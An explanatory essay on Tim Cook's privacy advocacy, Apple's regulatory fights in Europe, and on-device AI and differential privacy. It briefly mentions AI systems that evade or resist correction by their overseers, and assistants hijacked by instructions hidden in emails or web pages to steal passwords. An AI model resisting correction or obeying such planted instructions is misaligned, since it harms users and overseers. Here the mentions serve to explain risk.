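# Tim Cook on privacy and artificial intelligence, and Apple's case for private AI

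## What did Tim Cook mean by calling privacy a fundamental human right?

Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, as chief executive in August 2011. He had joined the company in 1998 and become chief operating officer in 2005. He ran Apple until John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, took over on 1 September 2026. Cook is now executive chairman, and Apple has said that his duties include dealing with policymakers around the world. For more than a decade he has told customers, students and regulators that privacy is a fundamental human right, and that companies can build good technology, including artificial intelligence, without amassing personal data.

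Cook could say this in large part because of how Apple makes money. In fiscal 2025 Apple took in more than $416 billion. About half came from the iPhone, and more than $100 billion came from services such as App Store commissions, iCloud storage and music subscriptions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns about three-quarters of its revenue that way. A company that sells targeted advertising earns more when it can better guess what each person will respond to, so it always has a reason to gather data. Apple has less reason to do so because the customer has already paid for the phone, but it still has some, because its services revenue also includes its own advertising sales and a very large yearly payment from Google.

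In AI, training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished model on a request, such as a question to an assistant. On-device processing means running the model on the user's own phone or computer, so the input does not have to go to a server. A company might want personal data for training, inference or both, and Cook has seldom said which he meant.

### From customers to citizens

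Cook's early case for privacy was about business incentives. In September 2014, weeks after thieves stole celebrities' private photographs from iCloud accounts, he published an open letter on Apple's website. He wrote that users of free services had begun to see that they were the product and not the customer. He said Apple had no need to build profiles from people's email or browsing because it sold devices, though he conceded that a small part of the company served advertisers.

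Cook was emphasizing privacy as a right by June 2015, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, gave him an award. He told the guests that people have a fundamental right to privacy and that the constitution and morality both require it. He said some of Silicon Valley's most successful companies were "gobbling up everything they can learn about you". He also attacked proposals to give the police a way around encryption, comparing them to leaving a key under the doormat, where a burglar can find it too.

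Eight months later, the FBI put the claim to its hardest test. It had the locked iPhone of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and it obtained a court order telling Apple to write a special version of the phone's operating system. The software would let agents try passcodes by machine without the phone erasing itself after ten wrong guesses. Cook refused in a public letter in February 2016. He granted that the FBI meant well but argued that such software, once it existed, would work as a master key for many other phones. The government withdrew in March, after a third party had got into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling on Apple's objections.

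In May 2018, Cook told graduates at Duke University that Apple rejected "the excuse" that good technology means giving up the right to privacy. Apple's alternative was to collect as little data as possible, which is a more demanding standard than keeping data safe from thieves and police. Cook later argued for the same standard in Brussels.

### The Brussels speech

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, hosted the world's privacy regulators in October 2018. It had announced Cook as keynote speaker for the public session in *Apple CEO Tim Cook joins stellar line-up for 2018 International Conference* (2018). Pfeifle, in *Apple CEO Cook*, put the audience in the European Parliament's plenary hall at roughly 1,000. The timing suited Cook because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had applied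 for five months, and in March the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Meyer (2018), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook Slams Tech’s ‘Data Industrial Complex’ Again*, reported that Cook went in "with all guns blazing".

Cook (2018) opened *Address at the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* by saying that platforms were magnifying the worst human tendencies, and that rogue actors and governments were using the platforms to divide people. He said this crisis was not imagined, exaggerated or "crazy". He named no company, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had used the word "crazy" in 2016 to describe the idea that false stories on Facebook had swayed the American election.

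Cook then cited "The Right to Privacy", which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890. It complained that gossip "has become a trade". Cook said this trade had since exploded into a "Data-Industrial Complex", a phrase that echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because Warren and Brandeis objected to newspapers that printed intimate details for everyone to read. Cook was complaining about companies that learn things about people without publishing them, so people may never find out what the companies know.

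In Cook's account, people leave traces of their likes, friendships, conversations and fears, each harmless by itself. Companies assemble, trade and sell these traces until they hold a lasting profile and may know a person better than that person does. Algorithms then use the profile to choose what to show, and the choices grow more extreme, "pounding our harmless preferences into hardened convictions". Cook joked that someone whose favourite colour is green ends up watching videos about the threat from people who like orange. He called the whole process surveillance and said that the stockpiles of data "serve only to enrich the companies that collect them".

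"Only" is too strong. A defender of the advertising business would first point out that the same data pays for free search, maps and email, and helps banks and mail services spot fraud.

Cook went on to praise the GDPR, asked the rest of the world to follow, and said that Apple was "in full support of a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States". It would rest on four rights:

- **Minimisation.** Companies should strip identities from customer data or, better, not collect it.
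- **Knowledge.** Users should always know what a company collects and what for.
- **Access.** Users should be able to get a copy of their data, correct it and delete it.
- **Security.** Companies must keep the data safe, since all the other rights depend on that.

Pfeifle recorded loud applause for the call for an American law. Congress took up comprehensive bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither.

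Near the end, Cook spoke briefly about artificial intelligence. He said that the technology "promises to learn from people individually to benefit us all", but that "advancing AI by collecting huge personal profiles is laziness, not efficiency". To be truly smart, he argued, AI had to respect human values, including privacy. He said that achieving both great AI and great privacy standards was possible and a responsibility, and that the dangers of getting it wrong were profound, a theme he later developed.

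The word "laziness" turns Cook's moral complaint into an engineering one, because it implies that a better method exists for developers who make the effort. He was claiming, as a matter of fact, that they can reach the same quality without the profiles. The only evidence he offered that morning was Apple's own example: "if we can do it, then everyone can do it". His sentence about being "truly smart" doesn't support the claim, since it makes respect for privacy part of the definition of intelligence, and a system that violated everyone's privacy could still answer questions very well. Later events supported him better than his argument did. The language models that came to dominate AI learned mostly from text and code gathered from the web, and advertising profiles played little part. But that text is also full of personal information, and hardly anyone whose words were used was asked.

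### What the word "right" adds

If privacy is a right, a company has to justify collecting personal data before it does so, and the user clicking "accept" out of fatigue may not be enough. A company could bargain over privacy if it were only a preference. Free email in exchange for a look at someone's reading habits would be a fair trade, and the number of people who accepted would be a decent measure of what privacy is worth to them.

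Cook's audience would have understood the phrase as it is used in EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and, in a separate article, personal data, but allows limits on these rights where they are necessary and proportionate. Cook's remark that "We aren't absolutist" was therefore consistent with calling privacy a fundamental right. But he never said what could justify limiting it. European judges have a test for that, even if they apply it roughly. Cook gave none, which makes it difficult for an outsider to tell whether Apple is honouring a right or following a policy it likes.

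Cook's position also leaves a tension about consent unresolved. He quoted Steve Jobs, who said in 2010 that privacy means people know what they are signing up for, "in plain language, and repeatedly". Jobs went on to say that some people want to share more than others, so companies should ask them. Cook's right to knowledge also relies on users' preferences, because he said that knowledge lets users decide which collection is legitimate. But minimisation requires the company to collect less, whatever its users would have agreed to.

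Cook's rivals raised a different objection, about money. In April 2018, after Cook had criticised Facebook on American television, Mark Zuckerberg called it "extremely glib" to suppose that a company can't care about people who don't pay it, and said that a service for everyone has to be one that everyone can afford. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in 2019 that privacy must not be a luxury good. The objection is especially strong against Cook because he calls privacy a human right, and a right shouldn't depend on buying an expensive phone. His best reply is the American privacy law he asked for, which would cover people who never buy anything from Apple.

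The weakest part of the speech is the link between its two harms, collecting data to build profiles and ranking content so that people see what hardens their views. Cook presented ranking as the step that follows profiling, but either can happen without the other. A data broker can sell profiles without showing anyone a video, and a platform can use aggregate data, without personal profiles, to promote whatever makes most users angry.

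The evidence on ranking is mixed as well. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in polarisation. In a 2025 study in the same journal, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds on X for ten days and found that showing people fewer hostile partisan posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Piccardi's team sorted posts by their content and needed no profile of the reader, which is some reason to think that ranking is a problem even without profiling.

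Cook's four rights deal mainly with collection. A platform with less data would target users less precisely, and a user who deleted a profile might see a different feed, but none of the four rights limits what an algorithm may promote. The GDPR goes a little further, with a right to object to some profiling and limits on fully automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 came closer to addressing what algorithms promote by requiring the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling.

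### Google, China and the tracking prompt

Cook's position was awkward because Apple took money from the company his speech seemed to describe. Google pays to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's browser. A witness in the American antitrust case against Google said Apple receives 36 per cent of the search advertising revenue that comes through Safari, so Apple's income from the arrangement rises with Google's advertising sales. In his August 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta put the payment for 2022 at an estimated $20 billion.

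Less than a month after Cook's Brussels speech, the news site Axios asked him about this in a television interview. He answered that Google's search engine was the best, and pointed to the controls Apple had built around it, such as private browsing and a feature that limits tracking across websites. He conceded that it was "not a perfect thing". In Cook's favour, a search advertisement depends heavily on the words just typed and needs less of a profile than most advertisements. But his defence rests on what users like. If large-scale data collection violates a right, the quality of the search results is irrelevant, and Apple could have set a different default and given up the money.

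Since February 2018, a state-owned company in the province of Guizhou has operated iCloud storage for users in mainland China, as Chinese law requires. Reuters reported at the time that Apple would also keep the encryption keys for those accounts in China, which would let Chinese authorities seek data through their own courts instead of American ones. Apple said it had argued against the rules and lost, and that the alternative was to withdraw the service. That October, Cook told Vice News that people should worry more about who holds the keys than where the servers are.

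Cook was right that the keys matter more, which is why the Chinese arrangement is worrying for data that Apple itself can unlock. The arrangement is also at odds with Apple's stance in 2016, when it could fight the FBI in public because an American court would hear the case. Apple had no comparable forum in China. A fair reading is that Apple defends the right to privacy where the law allows and otherwise complies. Most multinational companies do the same, but most of them don't call privacy a fundamental human right.

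Regulators have examined Apple's practice most closely in the case of App Tracking Transparency. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask permission before tracking iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt whose wording Apple largely sets. If the user agrees, Apple releases an identifier that lets advertisers recognise the device. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives opt-in rates of 11 to 15 per cent after the launch, and an industry average of 38 per cent for early 2026. Most people therefore refuse when an app has to ask, as Cook would have predicted. The dispute is over how far the prompt's wording pushed them to refuse.

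France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 for abusing its dominant position. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the purpose of Apple's consent prompt but condemned its design. Agreement through the prompt does not count as valid consent under French data protection law, so publishers have to show a second request. Users can therefore refuse in one step but must accept twice. Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps until a later software version, and then asked only once. France's privacy regulator had advised that small changes would remove the duplicate request and keep users' protection.

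The Autorité de la concurrence also found that small publishers suffered most, since large platforms have plenty of data of their own. That is an unfortunate result for a tool in the spirit of the Brussels speech, which criticized companies that stockpile data.

On 22 December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million on similar grounds. It held that Apple could have given users the same protection by letting developers obtain consent in a single step.

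The French fine is under appeal in Paris, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décisions 2025 ayant fait l'objet d'un recours*. The court had yet to rule on the merits when Gupta's directory entry, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* (2025), was last checked in October 2026. The prompt stayed in use meanwhile. In January 2026 a Paris judge declined to suspend it, which annoyed the trade associations that had requested the suspension. Those associations, Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM (2026), accused Apple of acting as if paying the fine were enough. Apple said it would appeal the Italian fine too, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

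Germany's competition authority obtained changes without fining Apple. It had provisionally found that Apple's prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, while the one for Apple's own advertising steered them towards agreeing. In August 2026 Apple promised to drop the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and to make the two prompts more alike. PPC Land notes that Apple rejected the authority's reasoning and that the promises bind it only in Germany. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will nevertheless apply in almost all EU countries. It also quotes Apple's view that the existing prompt was clear and that German data protection authorities agreed. *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the new version will come with iOS 27.2 and be compulsory in five countries.

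Apple defends the unequal treatment by saying that its own advertising uses data from within Apple's services and does not combine it with other companies' data. That difference is real, and it fits Cook's description in Brussels of a trade in scraps of personal data. But it is irrelevant to the right to minimisation he called for, which applies to any company that collects personal data, even if the company never shares it.

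A more cynical reading is that Apple wanted to push apps away from advertising, of which it generally gets no share, and towards payments, on which it often takes a commission. If so, it hardly worked. PPC Land cites a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, who compared Apple's store with Google's and found that the tracking prompt made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge upfront. This result also weakens the claim that "if we can do it, then everyone can do it", because few app makers who lost tracking data began charging upfront for their apps, as Apple does for its phones.

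### After Brussels

In January 2019 Cook wrote in *Time* magazine about data brokers, companies that buy and resell information about people, most of whom have never heard of them. A right of access is of little use to people who don't know which companies hold their data. Cook asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to create a clearinghouse where every broker would have to register and people could trace the sale of their data and delete it on demand.

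Two years later, in January 2021, he spoke by video to the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. This time he explained why collection and ranking go together, saying that platforms work on the theory that "all engagement is good engagement" because the longer people stay, the more data they leave behind.

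## What has Cook said about the dangers of AI and who should control them?

Cook warned about artificial intelligence more than a year before the Brussels speech, in his graduation address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 9 June 2017. According to the transcript in the MIT Alumni Association's *Apple CEO Tim Cook at MIT Commencement* (2017), he told the graduates that he was not worried about AI giving computers the ability to think like humans. He was more concerned about "people thinking like computers without values or compassion". His remedy was the humanities. He also quoted a warning from Pope Francis, whom he had met the year before, that humanity had never had such power over itself and had no assurance of using it wisely.

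Technology can do great things, Cook added, but "it doesn't want anything", so people have to supply the values. This is hard to dispute as a claim about responsibility, since a company can't blame its software, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry about the machines. Researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI worry that developers will train a system to reach some goal and that it will do so in a way nobody intended, possibly by evading the people who could correct it. Their concern mostly doesn't depend on AI wanting things as people do.

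Cook repeated the line on 3 December 2017 at China's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In the prepared text, Apple's *Tim Cook’s remarks at the 4th World Internet Conference* (2017), he says he worries about "people thinking like machines" and names privacy, security and decency as safeguards. The conference was an odd place to say so. BusinessLIVE's *Cook calls for privacy, security and humanity at Chinese internet conference* (2017) notes that Beijing uses it to promote a more censored and controlled internet. That summer, Apple had also removed apps for getting round Chinese censorship from its App Store there. Marinova's *‘I Believe Strongly in Freedoms.’ Tim Cook Responds to Criticism* (2017) reports his answer to critics three days later, when he said that if he based his actions on whether he would be criticised, he would "never do anything". His Wuzhen speech did not discuss states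 using machine learning to watch their citizens, which would seem to be a clear case of people thinking like machines.

### The interviews

On 6 June 2023, Robin Roberts of ABC's *Good Morning America* asked Cook what concerned him about AI. He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, held great promise but could be so powerful that "you worry about things like bias, things like misinformation", and "maybe worse in some cases".

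Roberts then asked about the risk of human extinction from AI. A week earlier, hundreds of business leaders and public figures, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, according to ABC's report of the interview, *Apple CEO Tim Cook says Vision Pro is 'tomorrow's engineering, today'* (Zahn, 2023). Cook replied, without using the word "extinction", that the field needed regulation and guardrails. He said the law would struggle to keep pace with such fast progress, so companies had to make their own ethical decisions and "regulate themselves", according to Saul's transcript, *Tim Cook was asked about extinction risks from AI*.

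A reader of Saul's post complained that Cook had avoided the question, which is fair, although "maybe worse" could cover many outcomes. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had gone further in March 2023 by signing an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. News reports did not list Cook among the well-known signatories of that letter or of the extinction statement.

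In November 2023 Cook discussed AI with the singer Dua Lipa on her podcast, *At Your Service*. He said that it might one day help to diagnose illness but could also do harm, and that it needed "rules of the road". He thought most governments were a little behind but catching up, and he expected some regulation within 12 to 18 months. He was right about Europe, where the EU's AI Act came into force nine months later, but the US Congress passed nothing comparable within 18 months.

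After Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, in June 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Josh Tyrangiel asked Cook about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact. In the answers reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook*, Cook was confident that the quality would be high but said it would be "short of 100 percent", and that he would never claim otherwise. Seven months later, Apple had to suspend its AI summaries of news alerts because some of them were false.

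Tyrangiel also asked whether moving into AI had tested Apple's values. Cook said it had not, because the company had started from those values and refused to veer from them. Apple was about to build ChatGPT into its products, so Tyrangiel asked whether Cook trusted Altman's judgement. Cook said only that choosing OpenAI was in the best interest of users. He acknowledged that a "parade of horribles" could follow from AI and said this was why Apple was being thoughtful, but he gave no examples.

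In December 2024 *Wired* asked Cook about OpenAI's aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match people across most intellectual work. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Opens Up About AI Plans, Vision Pro Future* quotes him as saying that AGI was "a ways away, at a minimum" and that "we'll sort out along the way what the guardrails need to be". Working out guardrails along the way is sensible for most products, because a company can fix what goes wrong. The people who worry most about AGI doubt that its makers could count on doing the same. If a system is capable enough to resist correction, its makers need the guardrails before they run it.

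In 2026 Cook spoke about AI mostly as a business matter. It was one of the subjects of a staff meeting on 5 February, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Cook Talks Immigration, Succession and AI at Meeting* (2026). In late July, after his last quarterly results as chief executive, Fox Business asked him about open-source AI, models that anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just released one that came close to the best American systems. Cook said that he had "nothing negative" to say about open-source models and that "they are useful", according to Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* (2026).

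That answer fits his views on privacy better than his views on guardrails. People who run an open model on a Mac don't have to send their data to any company, and Apple benefits when they buy Macs to do this. But anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Since Cook has called for guardrails, he might be expected to have some reservations about that.

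### Harms, duties and law

Cook names harms from errors and misuse, such as bias, misinformation and invented facts. In the *Wired* interview he added endless scrolling. These problems are real, and most are familiar from earlier technology. In the remarks above, he does not discuss loss of control over advanced systems, AI that helps someone build a weapon, or a few companies or governments gaining too much power through AI. One explanation is that Apple does not build the most powerful models, and Cook talks about what Apple sells. Still, Apple decides what an assistant may do on more than two billion devices, so it has good reason to care how AI behaves when it acts for people.

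Cook has changed his position on who should control AI without saying so. In April 2019, at a summit held by *Time* magazine, he argued that technology needed regulation because a lack of rules had done great damage to society. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Discusses Tech Regulation, Privacy, Education, Health, and More* paraphrases him as saying that he had become an advocate of regulation, to his own surprise, because he did not see companies setting basic limits and refusing to cross them. Four years later, he told ABC that companies had to regulate themselves because the law was too slow.

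The two positions are compatible, since a company can behave well while it waits for a law. But Cook's 2019 argument is a strong objection to relying on his 2023 one. If social media companies would not restrain themselves, he needs a reason to think AI companies will under at least as much competitive pressure, and he has not offered one. He also has not said what an AI law should contain. In Brussels he listed four rights that a privacy law should protect, but on AI he has asked only for guardrails and rules of the road.

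### The White House commitments

Apple accepted more specific duties on 26 July 2024, when the White House announced that it had become the sixteenth company to sign a set of voluntary AI commitments. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed them a year earlier. The signatories promised to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Other commitments covered marking AI-generated sound and images, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

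The dangers to test for went well beyond anything Cook had said in public. They covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment and a model's ability to copy itself. Apple thus signed a document that treats something close to loss of control as worth testing for.

It is doubtful how much these commitments bound Apple. They carried no penalties, and where they referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any on the market when the text was written in 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Apple's 2024 models were smaller, and its own published comparisons placed them behind the best version of GPT-4. Read strictly, the promise to test for dangerous behaviour might not have applied to any model Apple had built by then.

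Apple was more reluctant in Europe. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that more than a hundred companies had joined its AI Pact, a voluntary promise to start meeting parts of the AI Act early. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple.

### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The hardest test of Cook's support for regulation has been the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law. It requires the largest platforms to open certain functions to competitors, so a rival's assistant should be able to do what Apple's can on an iPhone. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, and announced that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it with that autumn's software.

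In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law would force it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device. A rival's assistant could then read and send messages, buy things, open files and act inside any app without the user watching. Apple added that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photographs. One common method is to hide instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read.

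As a safeguard, Apple had designed what it calls a Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between a rival assistant and the user's data. Apple offered to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the agent over 18 months, but the Commission refused. The statement quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, rather than Cook. Federighi blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively".

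The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from launching a new product. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he said Apple had not looked for a solution that complied with the law and had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen. Lefebvre noted in August, in *Siri AI en Europe* (2026), that the Commission had since published a page of questions and answers that gives a rather different account from Apple's.

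Apple and the Commission agree that Apple wanted to release its own assistant first and give rivals equal access later. Apple regards the delay as the time it needs to provide that access safely, while the Commission sees it as a head start during which people settle on an assistant. Regnier was right that the law does not forbid Siri AI, but Apple would risk a very large fine if it launched without opening the same functions to others. The DMA also lets a company take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect its operating system, provided it can justify them. So Apple could in principle finish the agent, defend it on those grounds and release everything together.

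Apple's privacy argument has merit. An assistant that reads every message and can act in every app is a serious risk if someone hijacks it, and a law that requires access for many companies makes it harder to collect as little data as possible. But an attacker could also try to hijack Siri AI, which Apple is willing to give the same access. Apple is also releasing Siri AI in the EU on Macs, which the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not cover. Mac owners can already permit other companies' AI programs to read files and operate apps. Phones hold more intimate data, so Apple may be right to be stricter there, but that is a better argument for careful permissions than for an 18-month lead.

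This was also the second such delay (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple kept its first AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing the same law, and released them there in April 2025. That September it asked the Commission to repeal the DMA. Favouring privacy law is consistent with opposing this competition law, but in 2019 Cook had looked to Europe to lead on regulating technology, and Apple has been much more enthusiastic about rules that mainly burden other companies.

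### Cook as Apple's envoy

Cook took part in the dispute through private talks. On 30 June 2026 he held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital rules. An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange", but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, judged that it settled very little.

AppleInsider's *Tim Cook has no intention of interfering with the John Ternus era* (2026) reports that Cook, as executive chairman, has taken on such talks to reduce Ternus's workload. Citing Bloomberg, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Cook would keep responsibility for relations with Washington and Beijing.

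So far Cook has spoken publicly more about children than about AI. In September he met European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen ahead of the UN General Assembly and discussed the EU KIDS Act, according to Mendes (2026) in *Tim Cook meets EU chief Ursula von der Leyen, discusses child safety*. The Commission's proposal would ban social media for children under 13 and give 13- and 14-year-olds limited accounts tied to a parent's. AppleInsider's *Apple government liaison Tim Cook talked child safety at the UN* (2026) found no mention of Siri AI. On 6 October Cook met the European Parliament's president in Strasbourg and welcomed a "harmonised, Europe-wide framework to keep kids safe". eNCA's *Apple's Cook praises EU over efforts to protect children online* (2026) adds that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had recently met Cook in California, and that Albanese said afterwards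 he wanted technology companies to support child-safety laws and more regulation of AI.

Cook has been less welcoming of regulation when the duty would fall on Apple. In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, he phoned Texas governor Greg Abbott to ask him to change or veto a bill that required app stores to check every user's age. Abbott signed it. Apple had objected that it would have to collect sensitive information from everyone who wanted an app, including adults who only wanted a weather forecast. This is the argument for data minimisation that Cook made in Brussels, and it is reasonable, but changing or vetoing the bill would also have spared Apple a costly obligation.

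Aymeric (2026) reported in *Siri AI* that the assistant had still not reached European iPhones by early October, although it already worked in French on Macs sold there. According to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, expected a further wait of about five months at best and saw the delay as a way to pressure Brussels. On that estimate, iPhone and iPad owners in the EU are still waiting in December 2026 and will get Siri AI in March 2027 at the earliest, about six months after Americans did.

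## Why would running AI on the device make it trustworthy?

Apple's objection to giving rival assistants deep access to the iPhone draws on an older idea, that personal data is safest when it never leaves its owner's device. Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can read, sell, leak or demand from Apple's servers data that Apple never received.
2. A model that runs on the user's own device can do its work without sending that data to Apple.
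3. So people who use such a model don't have to rely on Apple to treat their data well.

Apple can't lose data it doesn't have, which protects users better than a privacy policy that a company can rewrite and a court can override. But users still rely on Apple to build what it describes, because Apple writes the phone's software and can change what it sends out with any update. Outsiders can check some of this by watching what a phone transmits or by taking the software apart. Apple's licence forbids taking it apart, as Simon (2026) points out in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, though researchers have done it anyway.

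The argument also applies only to the copy of the data that the model reads. An email on an iPhone is usually on the mail provider's server too, and Apple holds the keys to most iCloud backups unless the owner has turned on a stronger setting. Summarising the email on the phone avoids making another copy but doesn't remove the existing ones.

### From fingerprints to language models

In 2013 Apple put a fingerprint reader in the iPhone 5s. The phone kept a mathematical description of the fingerprint in an isolated part of its processor, the Secure Enclave, and never sent it to Apple. Fingerprints were a sensible place to start because people can't change them after a theft, as they can a password. Apple followed the same rule in 2017 with Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. Face ID uses a neural network, and running one quickly on battery power required new hardware.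 The iPhone X had Apple's first Neural Engine, a set of circuits built for the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need, which could do up to 600 billion operations a second.

Face recognition suits the on-device argument almost perfectly, because the camera, the stored pattern and the answer are all on the phone. Many other tasks are similar. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security study, counts 320 model files on one test device running iOS 26.1. Apple's models in the study include ones that predict battery charging and sort mail.

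Language is harder, because a model needs a great deal of information about the world to summarise messages on any subject. In 2024, Apple Intelligence put a language model with about 3 billion parameters, or weights, on phones. In June 2026, Apple announced two successors. One also has 3 billion parameters, and the other, Core Advanced, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. According to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*, the strongest on-device models need an iPhone 17 Pro or later, or certain iPads and Macs.

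### What happens to one message

In October 2026, Simon used system logs, file activity and power readings to trace how Core Advanced handles requests on a MacBook Pro, such as summarising a long message from a friend. The tests used Apple's public commands, so an iPhone may process its automatic summaries slightly differently.

The whole process runs on the Mac, starting with a system service that receives the text and opens sessions with two separate programs. One holds two small safety models, which, judging by their names, screen the request. The other holds Core Advanced, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a small set of extra weights for the type of task. A compact part of the model picks the "experts", the blocks of weights that best suit the text, and loads them from storage into memory. It picks again about every 32 tokens. The model writes the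 summary token by token, while a much smaller model apparently predicts upcoming tokens to save time. The logs also contain references to checks on the output, including a list of forbidden tokens.

The main difficulty is fitting the model into memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 3 billion parameters would take up 6 gigabytes, a large part of a phone's memory. According to its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple cut the weights to 2 bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 0.75 gigabytes. Each weight can then have only four values, so Apple imitated the rounding during training so that the model could adjust. In its shorter account, Apple (2025) reported that compression lowered the score on a multilingual mathematics test by about 4.6 per cent and raised the score on a general knowledge test by 1.5 per cent.

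Core Advanced saves memory in another way, by leaving most of the model in storage. Simon found that Apple's model and its safety models were using 2.0 gibibytes of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the best open model in the test, but it was the least accurate of the four models.

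Apple is fairly frank about these limits. The 2025 technical report describes the 3-billion-parameter model as "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and Simon notes that Apple now tells developers in its guide to avoid basic maths, code and logical reasoning. In Apple's 2026 tests, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its predecessor on 45.6 per cent of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3 per cent. This is clear progress, but the tests don't compare the model with other companies' models.

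A model like this can handle a message about dinner, but Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page says that "sometimes you need a larger model" for more complex work. That model may run on Apple's own servers, called Private Cloud Compute, or on another company's. The on-device argument therefore applies to a useful but modest share of what people now ask AI to do.

### Learning from users without collecting their data

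A company that can't see what its users type has trouble finding out where its products fail. Since 2016 Apple's main answer has been differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to data so that totals remain useful while each person's contribution stays uncertain. Apple uses the local version, in which the device adds the noise before it sends anything. A method qualifies if, for any two values *x* and *x′* that a person's data might have, and for any report *y* that the device might send:

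Pr[*y* given *x*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*y* given *x′*]

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When epsilon is 0, the report reveals nothing about the data, because the report is equally likely whatever the data's value. The higher the epsilon, the more one report can reveal.

The simplest such method is randomised response. Suppose Apple wants to know how many people used a certain emoji today, and sets epsilon to 2. Each phone gives the right answer about 88 per cent of the time and the wrong one about 12 per cent of the time, a probability of 1/(e² + 1). A "yes" is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely from someone who used the emoji as from someone who didn't. An observer who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a particular person used the emoji should raise that to about 7 per cent after seeing a "yes" from that person's phone. An observer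 who started at 50 per cent should raise it to about 88 per cent.

Apple can still estimate how many people used the emoji. If 2,000 of 10,000 people used it, about 1,762 of them will report "yes", along with about 954 of the people who didn't, for a total of about 2,715. Apple knows that noise would produce about 1,192 "yes" reports if nobody had used it. Subtracting that number from the total and dividing by 0.762, the difference between the two probabilities, gives about 2,000, with a typical error of about 40.

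The protection weakens as a device sends more reports. The epsilons of the reports add together, so two independent reports about the same fact can shift the odds by a factor of 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55. How often a device reports therefore matters as much as how noisy each report is, and Apple did not disclose either at first.

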